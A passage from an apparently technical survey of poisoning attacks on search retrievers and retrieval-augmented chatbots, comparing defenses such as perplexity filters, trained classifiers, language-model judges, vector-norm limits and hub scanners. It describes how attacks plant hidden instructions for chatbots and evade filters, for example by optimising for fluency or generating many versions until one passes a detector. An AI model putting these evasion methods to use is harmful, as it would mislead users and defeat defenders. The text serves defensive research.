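All three versions got past the filter and kept most of the attack's success. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that these attacks did better against the filter than earlier attacks did without one. Success declined moderately as the weight on fluency increased.

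A windowed filter would be most likely to catch the short trigger, because its tokens are as unusual as before and are hidden only by averaging. Such a filter would be less effective against the fluency term, which pushes the attacker toward tokens that are individually easier to predict. The threshold was also as lenient as possible. A stricter one might have stopped more of the adaptive passages, but blocking those aimed at average perplexity would also have blocked a large share of legitimate passages.

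### Repetition

Text that no person would call fluent can also have low perplexity. A language model predicts a repeated phrase easily because it can copy the earlier occurrence. In another invented example, a text has 40 ordinary tokens at a log-probability of −3 and a ten-token trigger at −9, which gives a perplexity of 67. If the ordinary part appears twice and the second copy averages −0.5, the perplexity falls to 13, below the 20 of the clean text. Measuring perplexity over windows of the text would still expose the trigger, which hasn't changed.

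Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Adversarial Decoding*, give an example of low-perplexity nonsense. They adapted BEAST, a jailbreaking method that builds a text one likely token at a time, to attack dense retrievers. For queries about a games console, it produced phrases such as "Xbox Xbox on Xbox One Xbox Live Xbox console", which is gibberish even though each word is a likely continuation of the ones before it.

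Short triggers and low-cost access to embedding models make such tricks more practical. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) put triggers as short as ten tokens in front of hidden instructions for a chatbot. Their attack needs only the vectors that an embedding API returns. With one planted text per query, it placed that text in the top five results close to 100% of the time across 11 collections and eight embedding models. They also report that adaptive variants of the attack reliably bypass the existing defenses they tested.

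### Readable documents from Adversarial Decoding

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov wanted text that would pass as readable as well as predictable. Their attack starts with the message meant for the chatbot and adds 30 tokens. At each step, a language model proposes likely next tokens, and the search keeps the 30 best versions so far. Each version's score is the sum of its average similarity to the targeted queries and a readability score, which measures how strongly a language model favors "yes" over "no" when asked whether the text is readable. The attacker needs the retriever's vectors, but not its weights or access to the filter.

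The main retrieval test used queries about ten brands, such as Netflix and Costco, with 20 test queries per brand. The attacker planted three documents per brand, or five against GTE. At least one of them reached the top ten for 60.8% of the queries with Contriever, 36.0% with GTE and 41.0% with GTE-Qwen, a retriever built on a language model. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o for a passage that mentioned the brand many times, the rate with Contriever was 8.0%.

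The attack also works for a document the attacker already has. Zhang and colleagues took 20 pieces of misinformation and wrote test queries on their topics. Adding the optimized text raised the share of queries for which the document reached the top ten from 8.5% to 39.0% with Contriever and from 18.0% to 48.5% with GTE-Qwen.

Each filter's threshold was set to catch 80% of the adversarial texts, and its false positive rate was the share of ordinary MS MARCO documents it also removed. The perplexity filter, which used Llama 2, had a false positive rate of 13.3% against BEAST and 16.7% against Adversarial Decoding. A filter that used a language model to rate readability had a rate of 0% against BEAST and 63.3% against Adversarial Decoding.

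Perplexity therefore partly separated both kinds of text from ordinary documents. But in a list of 1,000 candidates, a false positive rate of 16.7% means losing about 167 legitimate documents. The sample also appears small, because all four rates are multiples of one thirtieth. If it contained 30 ordinary documents, the difference between 13.3% and 16.7% is one document.

The readable texts are not especially good writing. One uses the word "Netflix" six times in a 32-word sentence and sounds like a clumsy advertisement. The old term-spam score might catch this better than perplexity, but the comparison covered only perplexity and readability. People may also be less likely than the automated judge to flag these texts. In a separate check, three students rated sample texts at the attack's target readability level 3.9 out of 5 on average, while GPT-4o rated them 2.1.

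### Documents that a language model writes from the start

Attacks that use a language model to write all of their text may not need a fluency term. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such attack, DEJA, which plants a document that makes a chatbot answer vaguely, for example by describing an imaginary disagreement between sources. The document contains the query, a linking passage full of related vocabulary, and a misleading text that a language model rewrites over several rounds. The rewriting aims only to make the chatbot's answer less useful, with no penalty for high perplexity.

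The experiments used 100 queries from each of three question-answering collections. With Contriever as the retriever, the planted document reached the top five for at least 97.8% of the queries in each collection. To see whether a filter could find these documents, the researchers used Llama-2-7B to compare the perplexity of the planted documents with that of the legitimate passages retrieved alongside them.

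The reported AUC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial document has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen legitimate one. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Collection | Subject matter | AUC of the perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
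| Natural Questions | General factual questions | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 0.760 |
| FiQA | Financial advice | 0.197 |

Perplexity is nearly useless for detecting attacks on Natural Questions. It helps somewhat on HotpotQA, but any threshold that catches a useful share of the attacks also removes many legitimate passages. On FiQA, the adversarial documents are usually more predictable than the genuine ones, so a normal filter, which removes high-perplexity text, would remove the human advice and keep the attacks.

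A defender could reverse the rule for FiQA and flag text that is too fluent, which would give an AUC of 0.803. But the reversed rule would make detection worse on the other two collections, so the defender would have to know in advance whether adversarial text is more or less fluent than ordinary text. Flagging fluent text would also penalize careful writers and people who use language models honestly.

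DEJA is a static attack that does not adapt to the perplexity filter, so the low detection rates could fall even lower against an attack that does. An attacker trying to evade detection on HotpotQA could generate several versions of each document and keep those with low perplexity.

### What passing a filter costs the attacker

A lenient perplexity filter still has some use despite these failures. It takes one pass of a fairly small language model per document, and in the test on E5 it stopped unmodified GASLITE without removing any legitimate passages from the sample. Many other gradient attacks produce equally obvious nonsense, so the filter may well catch an attacker who runs published code unchanged. However, a similarly lenient threshold in the benchmark caught almost no PRADA, PAT or IDEM documents, because their edits leave most of the passage intact or read well.

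A filter can also make attacks less successful because the attacker must evade it while still fooling the ranker. PAT lost more than half its success against MiniLM when its triggers had to be fluent and fit the passage. The effect was larger in a 2020 study outside search, cited by Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov. Morris and colleagues found that attacks on several language tasks lost more than 70% of their success when the altered text had to be grammatical and keep its meaning.

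Later attacks have lost less effectiveness when constrained to produce fluent text. Ben-Tov and Sharif report only a moderate loss for GASLITE, although the attacker has to do more work. The attack can combine the gradients of the language model and the retriever only if both models divide text into the same tokens, so Ben-Tov and Sharif trained a version of GPT-2 with the retriever's vocabulary. Each round of the search then uses both models.

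Adversarial Decoding gives the clearest measure of how much readability reduces an attack's success, because it is compared with BEAST on the same queries and retrievers. With Contriever, the readable documents reached the top ten for 60.8% of the queries, compared with 67.0% for BEAST's gibberish. For first place, the rates were 18.4% and 24.0%. With GTE-Qwen, both methods reached the top ten for 41.0% of the queries and first place for 7.0%. Generating a document took less than two minutes on one GPU. The attacker has to know which retriever the system uses, since documents optimized for one retriever transferred poorly to others.

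A fluency requirement hinders attackers least when they start with a language model. IDEM outperformed less fluent attacks, and DEJA reached the top five almost every time without trying to control perplexity. Both attacks target one known query, so an ordinary sentence about that query can account for much of the gain in ranking. GASLITE, which has the harder task of covering many unseen queries with a few passages, is the only one of the three that a fluency requirement still weakens. A perplexity filter therefore mainly hinders attackers who want broad coverage from a handful of documents, and does little against someone who writes a separate, readable page for each query.

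## Classifiers and language models as detectors of adversarial documents

Perplexity and grammar filters detect bad writing, so they do little against well-written adversarial documents. Defenders can instead train a supervised classifier to distinguish documents from before and after an attack. The classifier can use any regular difference between the two groups, including differences that a human reader would miss. Defenders can also skip the training and ask a large language model whether a document looks manipulated.

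### Training a detector on pairs

Chen and colleagues built supervised detectors for their benchmark by fine-tuning BERT and its successor RoBERTa on original passages, labeled 0, and attacked ones, labeled 1. For each document d, the model produces two numbers, z₀ for "original" and z₁ for "adversarial", and turns them into a probability:

g(d) = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁).

Training minimizes −log g(d) for the attacked passages and −log(1 − g(d)) for the originals. When g(d) is 0.9, an attacked passage adds 0.11 to the loss and an original adds 2.30. After training, the detector flags every document whose probability g(d) exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. A defender who wants fewer false positives can raise the threshold.

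The training set contains each original document and an edited version of it. The two groups therefore cover the same subjects, and the classifier has to rely on the edits to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues trained one version on the document alone and another on the document together with the query.

### Known attacks and new ones

The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa without the query. Guessing would again score 50%.

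| Trained on | PRADA | PAT | IDEM | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 99.8% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 66.1% |
| PAT | 55.6% | 99.9% | 50.0% | 68.4% |
| IDEM | 49.7% | 54.6% | 96.9% | 67.6% |
| All three | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.1% | 98.0% |

A detector trained on one attack is almost useless against the others. RoBERTa trained on PRADA caught 0.39% of PAT's passages and none of the 3,472 from IDEM. It passed 99.9% of the original passages, so a search engine's operators would see hardly any false alarms and no sign that attacks were getting through. Across all three attacks, the acceptability model from the previous section does better (about 73%) than any RoBERTa detector trained on just one of them.

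After training on PRADA, BERT scored lower than RoBERTa on that attack (95.0%) but transferred slightly better to others, catching 10.8% of PAT's passages and 6.1% of IDEM's. RoBERTa may have relied on a trace that PRADA's software leaves in the text, such as unusual spacing or capitalization, which would explain both its near-perfect score on PRADA and its failure on other attacks. Chen and colleagues did not examine what the classifiers had learned.

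Training on all three attacks raises accuracy to 98.0%, but the test includes only those same attacks. Chen and colleagues did not train on two attacks and test on the third, which would have shown whether training on varied attacks helps detect a new one.

A detector can even score text unlike its training data as less suspicious than ordinary text. *DeRAG* (2025) presents an attack that alters queries instead of documents, and tests an existing RoBERTa detector on 483 altered and 300 clean queries. The AUC was 0.20, so for a random pair of one altered and one clean query, the detector usually gave the clean query the higher suspicion score.

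### Why reading the query backfires

A detector is more accurate on the benchmark's pairs when it receives the query as well as the document. Adding the query raises the accuracy of RoBERTa trained on all three attacks from 98.0% to 99.4%. The query also helps a little with attacks not used in training. RoBERTa trained on IDEM classified 68.2% of the PAT test set correctly with the query and 54.6% without it, probably because both attacks add text related to the query.

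The advantage disappears in the benchmark's list-wise task, where the detector filters whole candidate lists before MiniLM ranks them. Without a filter, MRR@10 was 0.3919 on clean lists and 0.3599 under attack.

| Detector | Threshold | Ordinary documents flagged | Adversarial documents caught | Relevant passages lost per query | MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no query | 0.50 | 4.3% | 94.2% | 0.05 | 0.3793 |
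| BERT, no query | 0.99 | 2.2% | 90.8% | 0.02 | 0.3856 |
| BERT with query | 0.50 | 2.0% | 95.7% | 0.29 | 0.2803 |
| BERT with query | 0.99 | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.15 | 0.3345 |
| RoBERTa, no query | 0.50 | 1.6% | 97.7% | 0.02 | 0.3836 |
| RoBERTa, no query | 0.99 | 1.2% | 96.8% | 0.02 | 0.3852 |
| RoBERTa with query | 0.50 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.13 | 0.3447 |
| RoBERTa with query | 0.99 | 0.5% | 98.9% | 0.10 | 0.3561 |

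All four settings with the query leave the ranking worse than the attack alone did. RoBERTa with the query flags only 0.8% of ordinary candidates at the usual threshold, but it removes 0.13 relevant passages per query. Most queries have a single relevant passage, so that passage is roughly 16 times as likely as an average candidate to be flagged.

The training examples probably cause this. The original passages all came from rank 51 or lower, so few of them answered the query. Each attack then made its passage look more relevant. A classifier that sees the query can do well on such data by treating a close match as a sign of manipulation. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the detector starts to work like a relevance model. Adding genuine answers to the training set, labeled as originals, might correct this, but they did not try it.

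Without the query as input, RoBERTa removes relevant passages at about its overall false positive rate, and filtering restores about three quarters of the MRR@10 lost to the attack. The best result in the table, 0.3856, comes from the setting that catches the fewest adversarial documents. Removing a relevant passage lowers MRR@10 so much that a detector that catches slightly fewer adversarial documents can produce a better ranking if it also removes fewer relevant passages.

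### When attacks are rare

RoBERTa without the query performs almost as well as the detector in the earlier example, which was right 98% of the time. It removes 97.7% of adversarial documents and 1.6% of ordinary ones. If three of 1,000 candidates were adversarial, it would probably remove all three, along with about 16 ordinary documents.

In general, if π is the share of adversarial documents, a the detection rate and b the false positive rate, then the share of removed documents that really are adversarial is

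π · a / (π · a + (1 − π) · b).

In the example, this share is 15.5%, even though the detector is right about 98% of the time. It falls further as attacks become rarer. The last row of the table matches the GASLITE experiments, in which the attacker planted ten passages in all of MS MARCO.

| Adversarial documents | Caught | Ordinary documents removed | Ordinary documents removed per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
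| 3 in 1,000 | 2.9 | 16 | 5 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 2.9 | 1,600 | 550 |
| 10 in 8.8 million | 9.8 | 141,000 | 14,400 |

The false positive rate was measured on BM25's candidates and may differ for a whole collection. But it would have to be about one in 900,000 for half of the removals in the last row to be correct. A defender would need millions of legitimate documents to measure a rate that low.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers RoBERTa's false positive rate only from 1.6% to 1.2%. RoBERTa therefore assigns a probability above 0.99 to about three quarters of the documents it wrongly flags at 0.5, and its confidence in these mistakes is as high as in most of its correct decisions.

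For search quality, what counts is how many queries lose their answer. After filtering, nearly all the adversarial documents are gone, so the same detector would probably leave a clean list at about 0.384 as well, some 0.008 below the unfiltered value. It gains 0.0237 on an attacked list. If p is the share of queries with attacks like those in the benchmark, the filter pays off when

0.0237 · p > 0.0083 · (1 − p),

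or when p is above 26%. For BERT without the query at the stricter threshold, the same estimate gives 20%. An operator who considers promoted spam worse than MRR suggests would accept a lower share.

Checking only the documents that users will see limits how many legitimate documents are wrongly removed. With a false positive rate of 1.6%, a detector that checks the top ten results would wrongly remove one document for about every six queries and would not affect the rest of the collection.

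### Detecting injected text

The three attacks in the benchmark need a surrogate model or a generator. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin studied injections that take almost no effort. Besides the query and sentence injections described earlier, they tested keyword injection, which puts only the query's important words into an unrelated passage. The attacker can repeat the insertion and place it at the start, middle or end of the passage.

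These attacks work best on passages that are already somewhat relevant to the query. When Tamber and Lin added the query to passages ranked fifth, 54.6% rose to first with the dense retriever BGE-large and 71.1% with the reranker MonoT5-large. For sentence injection, an attacker can have a language model write a relevant passage and then insert the unwanted sentence. When GPT-4o wrote passages of about 100 words, the injected versions ranked first for 14.6% to 38.8% of queries across five dense retrievers, compared with at most 10% for existing passages.

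Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to detect the injections, both based on ModernBERT, a more recent relative of BERT. The training data for both included the same kinds of query and keyword injections, but the sentence injections used random sentences from MS MARCO for one classifier and hateful statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written text, for the other. The table shows how often each classifier flagged legitimate passages and missed injected ones.

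| Collection | Sentences used in training | Legitimate passages flagged | Queries missed | Random sentences missed | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (2019 queries) | Random | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| | Hateful | 0.7% | 0.1% | 26.3% | 0.5% |
| FiQA (financial advice) | Random | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| | Hateful | 12.6% | 3.0% | 12.9% | 0.4% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | Random | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
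| | Hateful | 1.5% | 11.6% | 12.2% | 0.8% |
| TREC-COVID (pandemic research) | Random | 1.4% | 0.2% | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| | Hateful | 1.2% | 1.0% | 23.7% | 5.3% |

The classifier trained on random sentences detected hateful ones almost as well as the one trained on hateful sentences, except on TREC-COVID. The one trained on hateful sentences missed up to a quarter of the random ones, so variety in the training text helps. Both classifiers performed far better on new content than the benchmark's detectors did on new attacks, but the classifiers' test was easier because only the inserted words changed, not the form of the attack.

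The specialist's weakness against query injection is harder to explain, because both classifiers had the same training on this attack. The specialist missed 11.6% of these attacks on SciFact and 10.2% on Climate-FEVER. The queries in both collections are claims, and query injection is especially effective with claims. Adding one copy of the query to a random passage moved it to first place with MonoT5-large in 85.2% of cases on SciFact and 98.9% on Climate-FEVER.

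On FiQA, the specialist flagged 12.6% of the passages, or about 7,300 of the 57,638. Tamber and Lin suggest that it misclassified the coarse language of forum posts as injected abuse. Even the 1.2% rate on MS MARCO corresponds to about 106,000 legitimate passages. Tamber and Lin's attacks also inserted sentences verbatim, and they expect that real attackers could blend in their text more carefully.

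### Language models as relevance judges

Some search systems ask a large language model to rate a passage's relevance to a query, usually from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Query injection hardly ever fools these models, but sentence injection can. When Tamber and Lin put one unrelated sentence at the start of a relevant passage, GPT-4o still gave it a 3 in 53.2% of cases. The much smaller Llama-3.1 8B did so in 22.6%, so the stronger model was easier to fool.

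They then added instructions to GPT-4o's prompt to score a passage 0 if it contained harmful content irrelevant to the query, and never to give a 3 to a passage with completely unrelated content. The table shows the results for the 2019 queries, averaged over different insertions. The last column is the average difference between the model's scores and human scores.

| Prompt | Random sentence: scored 3 | Random sentence: scored 2 or 3 | Hateful sentence: scored 3 | Hateful sentence: scored 2 or 3 | Difference from human scores |
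|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.5% | 96.6% | 24.0% | 76.9% | 0.563 |
| Hardened | 9.8% | 89.5% | 0.9% | 16.9% | 0.637 |

The new prompt works well against hateful sentences. With random sentences, the share of passages scored 3 falls by about 33 percentage points, but the share scored 2 or 3 falls by only about 7. This is consistent with the instruction, which only ruled out a 3. A 2 is also defensible because the scale uses it for an answer hidden among extraneous information. Relevance scores are not designed to measure manipulation, and a passage can answer the question and also carry an advertisement.

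The hardened judge also agreed less with human assessors. The average difference between its judgments and theirs grew by 13% for the 2019 queries and 22% for the 2020 queries. Tamber and Lin did not determine which passages caused the change.

### Language models as filters

A filter can instead check whether the text looks suspicious. Checking readability was enough to detect BEAST's predictable nonsense, but later attacks are harder to recognize.

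Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, compared filters on four poisoning attacks. The paper's own attack, also called SilentRetrieval, targets chatbots that retrieve passages. It takes the genuine passage that ranks highest for a question, rewords it so that text can be added without lowering its rank, and has a language model add a sentence with a false answer in the same style. In a collection of 361,000 passages, one such document per question reached the top ten for 84.6% of the questions. PoisonedRAG, an older attack, joins text that gets the document retrieved to text that misleads the chatbot.

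The table shows the share of each attack's documents that the filters detected. The trained detector learned only from HotFlip-style passages like those of Zhong and colleagues. For comparison, the last column shows how many documents human annotators found suspicious in a separate study.

| Attack | Perplexity above 50 | GPT-4 | Trained detector | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 94.2% | 89.3% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
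| PoisonedRAG | 78.6% | 71.4% | 52.3% | 56.7% |
| GASLITE, fluent version | 12.3% | 24.6% | 41.7% | |
| SilentRetrieval | 8.7% | 14.2% | 34.2% | 14.7% |
| Legitimate documents | about 5% | not reported | not reported | 7.3% |

GPT-4's 89.3% result is therefore for gibberish documents from 2023, which a perplexity filter detects slightly more often and with much less compute. GPT-4 detects twice as many documents as perplexity does against the fluent version of GASLITE, but still misses three quarters of them.

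Without false positive rates, the lowest figures are hard to interpret. The annotators flagged 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's documents and 7.3% of the legitimate ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. If GPT-4 flagged legitimate documents at a similar rate, its 14.2% would be little evidence that it can detect the attack. The trained detector's result is also hard to interpret. It appears to do best against SilentRetrieval, but flagging a third of all documents at random would work about as well.

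Qian designed SilentRetrieval and reimplemented the other attacks, so the comparison may favor SilentRetrieval. The attack is adapted to the perplexity filter because it limits perplexity to 50, the filter's threshold, but it was not optimized against GPT-4 or the trained detector. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might detect more, although attackers can also use current models.

### What combined defenses achieved against SilentRetrieval

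The filters would not have reduced the attack's success by much. Without a defense, the chatbot endorsed the false answer for 57.5% of the questions. If GPT-4 removed 14.2% of the planted documents at random, that rate would fall to about 49%.

Qian got better results from defenses that don't try to identify adversarial documents. A small MiniLM reranker lowered the attack success rate to 46.8%, and combining the dense retriever with BM25 before reranking lowered it to 41.5%. Having the chatbot answer from each of five passages separately and take a majority vote lowered it to 38.2%. All three defenses together lowered it to 25.6%, but answers took about six times as long. With ten passages instead of five, the rate fell to 21.3% and answers took eleven times as long.

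These numbers are for a static attack. Qian also tested an attacker who included the reranker's score in the objective. Against the reranker alone, the share of questions with the planted document in the top ten rose from 73.2% to 79.4%, and the success rate rose from 46.8% to 51.2%. When the system also used BM25, the success rate rose from 41.5% to 44.1%. This attack took about three times as long per document. Qian did not run an adaptive attack against the majority vote, so the lowest success rates may understate the risk from an adaptive attacker.

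### Evading and retraining detectors

Researchers often give a detector only a static test, running it on finished adversarial documents. *Led to Mislead* tests CRAFT this way. CRAFT's documents drew the fewest spam flags of any attack in the paper's comparison, about as few as the original documents.

A few tests also rewrite the documents. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tries a three-filter defense on poisoned texts that GPT-4 had paraphrased or people had rewritten by hand. The defense reportedly remained highly effective on five datasets. But neither GPT-4 nor the human writers used the filters' decisions to choose among versions, so the rewriting was a fairly weak way to find texts that the filters miss.

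*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tests more targeted attacks on a language model that identifies poisoned texts. An attacker familiar with the system either hides instructions to the model in the text or includes the correct answer to make the text appear harmless. Detection stayed accurate in both cases. However, this system has an easier task than an ordinary filter. Traceback begins after someone has observed a bad answer, as Tran, Dang and colleagues explain in *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), so the model is given the answer to investigate.

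The attack by Zhang and colleagues from the previous section is the clearest success against a language-model filter. The filter could reliably catch the attack only by removing most ordinary documents as well. The attack's objective includes a readability rating that stands in for the filter, so the attacker never needs access to the real one.

Defenders can respond by retraining. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) does this for a related task, recognizing machine-written text. Its attacker and detector take turns improving during training. With 32 examples, the smallest setting, the detector reached 99.5% accuracy on one dataset, compared with 86.1% for ordinary RoBERTa. With 64 examples, ordinary RoBERTa already reached 99.4%, so the method helps most when examples are scarce. A search engine facing a new attack would also have few examples, but whether the method works for adversarial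 documents in search is an open question.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Tamber and Lin optimized an attack against their trained classifiers, and Qian's adaptive attack targeted only the reranker. But Chen and colleagues released their dataset, so an attacker can train a similar detector and test documents on it before publishing them.

An attacker might evade a detector simply by generating many versions of a document. RoBERTa without the query, trained on all three attacks, misses 6.4% of IDEM's documents. If each version independently had that chance of slipping through, an attacker who generated 40 would have about a 93% chance of getting at least one past the detector. Versions of the same document resemble each other, so the attacker would probably need more than 40 to have the same chance, but a language model can write hundreds cheaply.

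## Detectors that read embeddings, gradients and attention

Even when an adversarial document reads well, raising its score may push values inside the model to levels that ordinary text rarely produces. A defender with access to the model can check the length and direction of the document's embedding, the gradient of its score, or the attention a language model gives it while writing an answer. Unlike the trained classifiers, most of these detectors need no examples of attacks. But if the model is public, the attacker can compute the same values.

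### Vector length

The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths as well as on the angle between them:

E(q) · E(p) = ‖E(q)‖ · ‖E(p)‖ · cos(q, p).

Suppose the query's vector has length 1. With dot-product scoring, a useful passage whose vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the query scores 0.8. A planted passage whose vector has length 3 and a cosine of 0.4 scores 1.2, so it ranks higher. With cosine scoring, the planted passage would score 0.4 and rank below the useful one, however long its vector is.

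GASLITE makes heavy use of this weakness. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked single known queries on Contriever-MS, the version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO. Passages stuffed with the query had an average dot product of 1.62 with it, while GASLITE's passages reached 3.65. On mMPNet, another retriever that uses the dot product, GASLITE's advantage over stuffing was proportionally smaller (41.2 to 27.1). It is still an open question why some models let an attacker produce such long vectors and others don't.

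A norm filter removes every passage whose vector is longer than a set limit. It adds almost no computation, because the system has already computed the vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif set the limit to the length of the longest vector among legitimate passages, so the filter produced no false positives. It stopped the standard version of GASLITE on Contriever-MS.

A norm-limited variant of GASLITE adds a penalty for long vectors to the attacker's objective. With ten planted passages per subject, it achieved an appeared@10 of 9.6% despite the filter, compared with about 0% for earlier attacks. Without a defense, a single GASLITE passage was enough to reach the top ten for every query about a subject on the Contriever models. The filter therefore prevented most of the attack's success even though the attacker knew about it.

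Fluency filtering did much worse, since GASLITE's fluent variants kept most of their success. Many different texts have vectors that point in nearly the same direction, so an attacker can often find one that also reads well. The vector's length, however, is part of the score. In the example, a passage whose vector has length 3 needs a cosine of only 0.27 with the query to match the useful passage's score. If a filter limits the length to 1.2, the passage needs a cosine of 0.67, so the attacker has to find text that matches the query almost as well as a real answer does.

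The comparison is rough because the fluency result comes from E5 and the length result from Contriever-MS. Ben-Tov and Sharif also expect that a better balance between length and similarity is possible, which would raise the 9.6%. The filter doesn't help retrievers that already score by cosine, such as E5.

### Hubs and crowded embedding spaces

Once vector length no longer affects similarity, the attacker has to find a direction that matches many queries. A vector that is close to unusually many queries is called a hub. Hubs occur naturally in high-dimensional spaces, and GASLITE is meant to create one by maximizing a vector's similarity to the average query.

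The clearest example of how far this can go comes from image search, where the attacker can adjust every pixel slightly. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) describes an image optimized on 100 random captions that ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions. The natural hub that ranked first most often did so for 102.

Some embedding spaces may make hubs easier to create. In an anisotropic space, the vectors crowd together in one direction, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine. If the directions were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, a typical cosine between unrelated texts would be around 1/√768, or 0.04. Ben-Tov and Sharif measured the average cosine between toxic statements and unrelated search queries, and found 0.016 for MiniLM and 0.685 for E5.

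A short calculation shows why crowding might help an attacker. If many query vectors of length 1 have an average cosine of ρ with each other, their mean has a length of about √ρ, and its average cosine with the queries is also about √ρ. A passage that points exactly along the mean therefore has an average cosine with the queries of 0.2 when ρ = 0.04 and 0.84 when ρ = 0.7. But ordinary passages are also closer to the queries in a crowded space, so the planted passage has to beat higher scores, and the calculation doesn't show whether crowding helps the attacker overall.

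In the GASLITE experiments, cosine-similarity retrievers with more crowded (anisotropic) embedding spaces were generally easier to attack with a single passage, and E5 was consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM. This is a correlation across five models that also differ in other ways, such as their training, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave the cause to later work. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that the success of corpus poisoning varied substantially not only between retrievers but also between datasets and with the number of planted documents.

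*Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) studies coordinated poisoning of vector search, with defenses that check each document before it enters the collection. The attack survived the combined defenses on five embedding models whose anisotropy differed by a factor of about twelve. It was also more successful on a collection with more evenly spread vectors, where 89.9% of single planted documents passed the check, compared with 50.6% on a more crowded one. The paper attributes this difference to the larger number of outlying directions available to the attacker in a broad collection. These findings don't contradict the GASLITE result, because they concern a different attack and partly the collection instead of the model. But they make it doubtful that training retrievers to spread their vectors more evenly would be a defense by itself.

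The same work shows that attacks are hard to recognize by their position in the embedding space. The strongest trained detector perfectly separated planted documents from legitimate documents elsewhere in the space (AUC 1.0), but its AUC was only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, against legitimate documents on the same niche subject. It had learned to recognize unusual locations, where honest pages about rare subjects are also found.

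### Searching a collection for hubs

A defender can look for hubs directly by running many queries and counting which documents keep turning up. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that does this, which they present in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*. It samples 10,000 queries, half of them random document vectors and half the centers of document clusters, and retrieves the top 20 results for each. High positions and close matches count for more. The scanner then compares each document's count h with the median:

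z = (h − median) / MAD,

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance from the median. If the median document appears 30 times and the MAD is 15, a document that appears 330 times has a z of 20. Using medians keeps a few extreme hubs from distorting the scale.

A second check scores from 0 to 1 how widely the queries that retrieve a document are spread across subjects. Hubs made for all queries scored 0.92, and hubs made for one subject scored 0.06. A third check adds random noise to the queries and counts the document's hits again, because some artificial hubs lose most of their hits when the queries shift slightly.

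On the financial collection FiQA, with about 5,000 documents, the five most suspicious documents were the five planted hubs. On two image collections, nine of the ten planted hubs were among the top ten. However, the hubs were optimized vectors, so the attacker did not have to find a text or image that produces them. Real text may reach less extreme positions, which would make the attack weaker but also harder to spot.

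Habler and colleagues also scanned a million ordinary MS MARCO passages. Only one in a thousand scored above 5.0, and none above 10, while the planted hubs in the other experiments had scored between 13 and 17. The gap is encouraging, but the scores come from collections of very different sizes.

The global scan can miss an attack on a single subject. In one test, the data contained ten hubs planted to attract queries on one subject and 15 harmless hubs that attracted all kinds of queries. None of the planted hubs had one of the ten highest scores. When the scan used only queries on the targeted subject, it found all ten. GASLITE's Harry Potter attack also targets a single subject, so a defender would have to scan each subject separately, with queries that resemble what users really ask.

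The attacks in these tests were not designed to evade the scanner, and Habler and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. One obvious adaptation would be to divide the targeted queries among more passages, so that each passage appears less often. An attacker who targets a single query doesn't need to do that, because the planted document should not appear in results for other queries.

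### Groups among the retrieved passages

Attackers who want to mislead a chatbot often plant several passages that support the same false answer. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, present CoordGuard, a detector that looks for such groups among the five passages retrieved for a query. For each pair of passages i and j, it computes

W(i, j) = cos(i, j) · min( cos(q, i), cos(q, j) ).

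CoordGuard gives a pair of passages a high score only if they resemble each other and both match the query. Two planted passages with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.8 each to the query score 0.72, while two independent sources with a similarity of 0.6 to each other, and 0.8 and 0.7 to the query, score 0.42. CoordGuard links the pairs whose scores stand out from the rest and can remove the most suspicious group before the chatbot reads the passages.

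The method is limited because good sources about the same fact also resemble each other. Across seven embedding models, the AUC for telling poisoned from clean results ranged from 0.657 to 0.740. On Natural Questions, removing a group of similar passages whenever one appeared lowered the attack success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%. This rate is the share of false answers among queries for which at least one planted passage was retrieved. But without an attack, the chatbot's accuracy fell from 32.8% to 19.2%, because the detector removed passages for about 90% of clean queries. A more cautious version, which used a different embedding model, kept accuracy at 31.5% but left the attack success rate at 33.1%. Li and colleagues tested several variations of the attack but did not optimize one against the complete defended system.

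### Gradients under small random changes

Defenders can use gradients, which attackers use to find words that raise a passage's score, to test how fragile that score is. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) is based on the idea that an optimized passage may get its high score from a few tokens. If random changes hide some of those tokens, the model's response should vary more than it would for an ordinary passage, whose relevance is spread over the whole text.

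ProGRank processes each candidate passage 20 times. In each run, it hides about a tenth of the passage's tokens at random and switches on dropout, which disables random parts of the model. It then computes the gradient g of the similarity score with respect to a small group of the model's weights. The first measure is the agreement between the gradients:

Rep = ‖average of g‖ / √(average of ‖g‖²).

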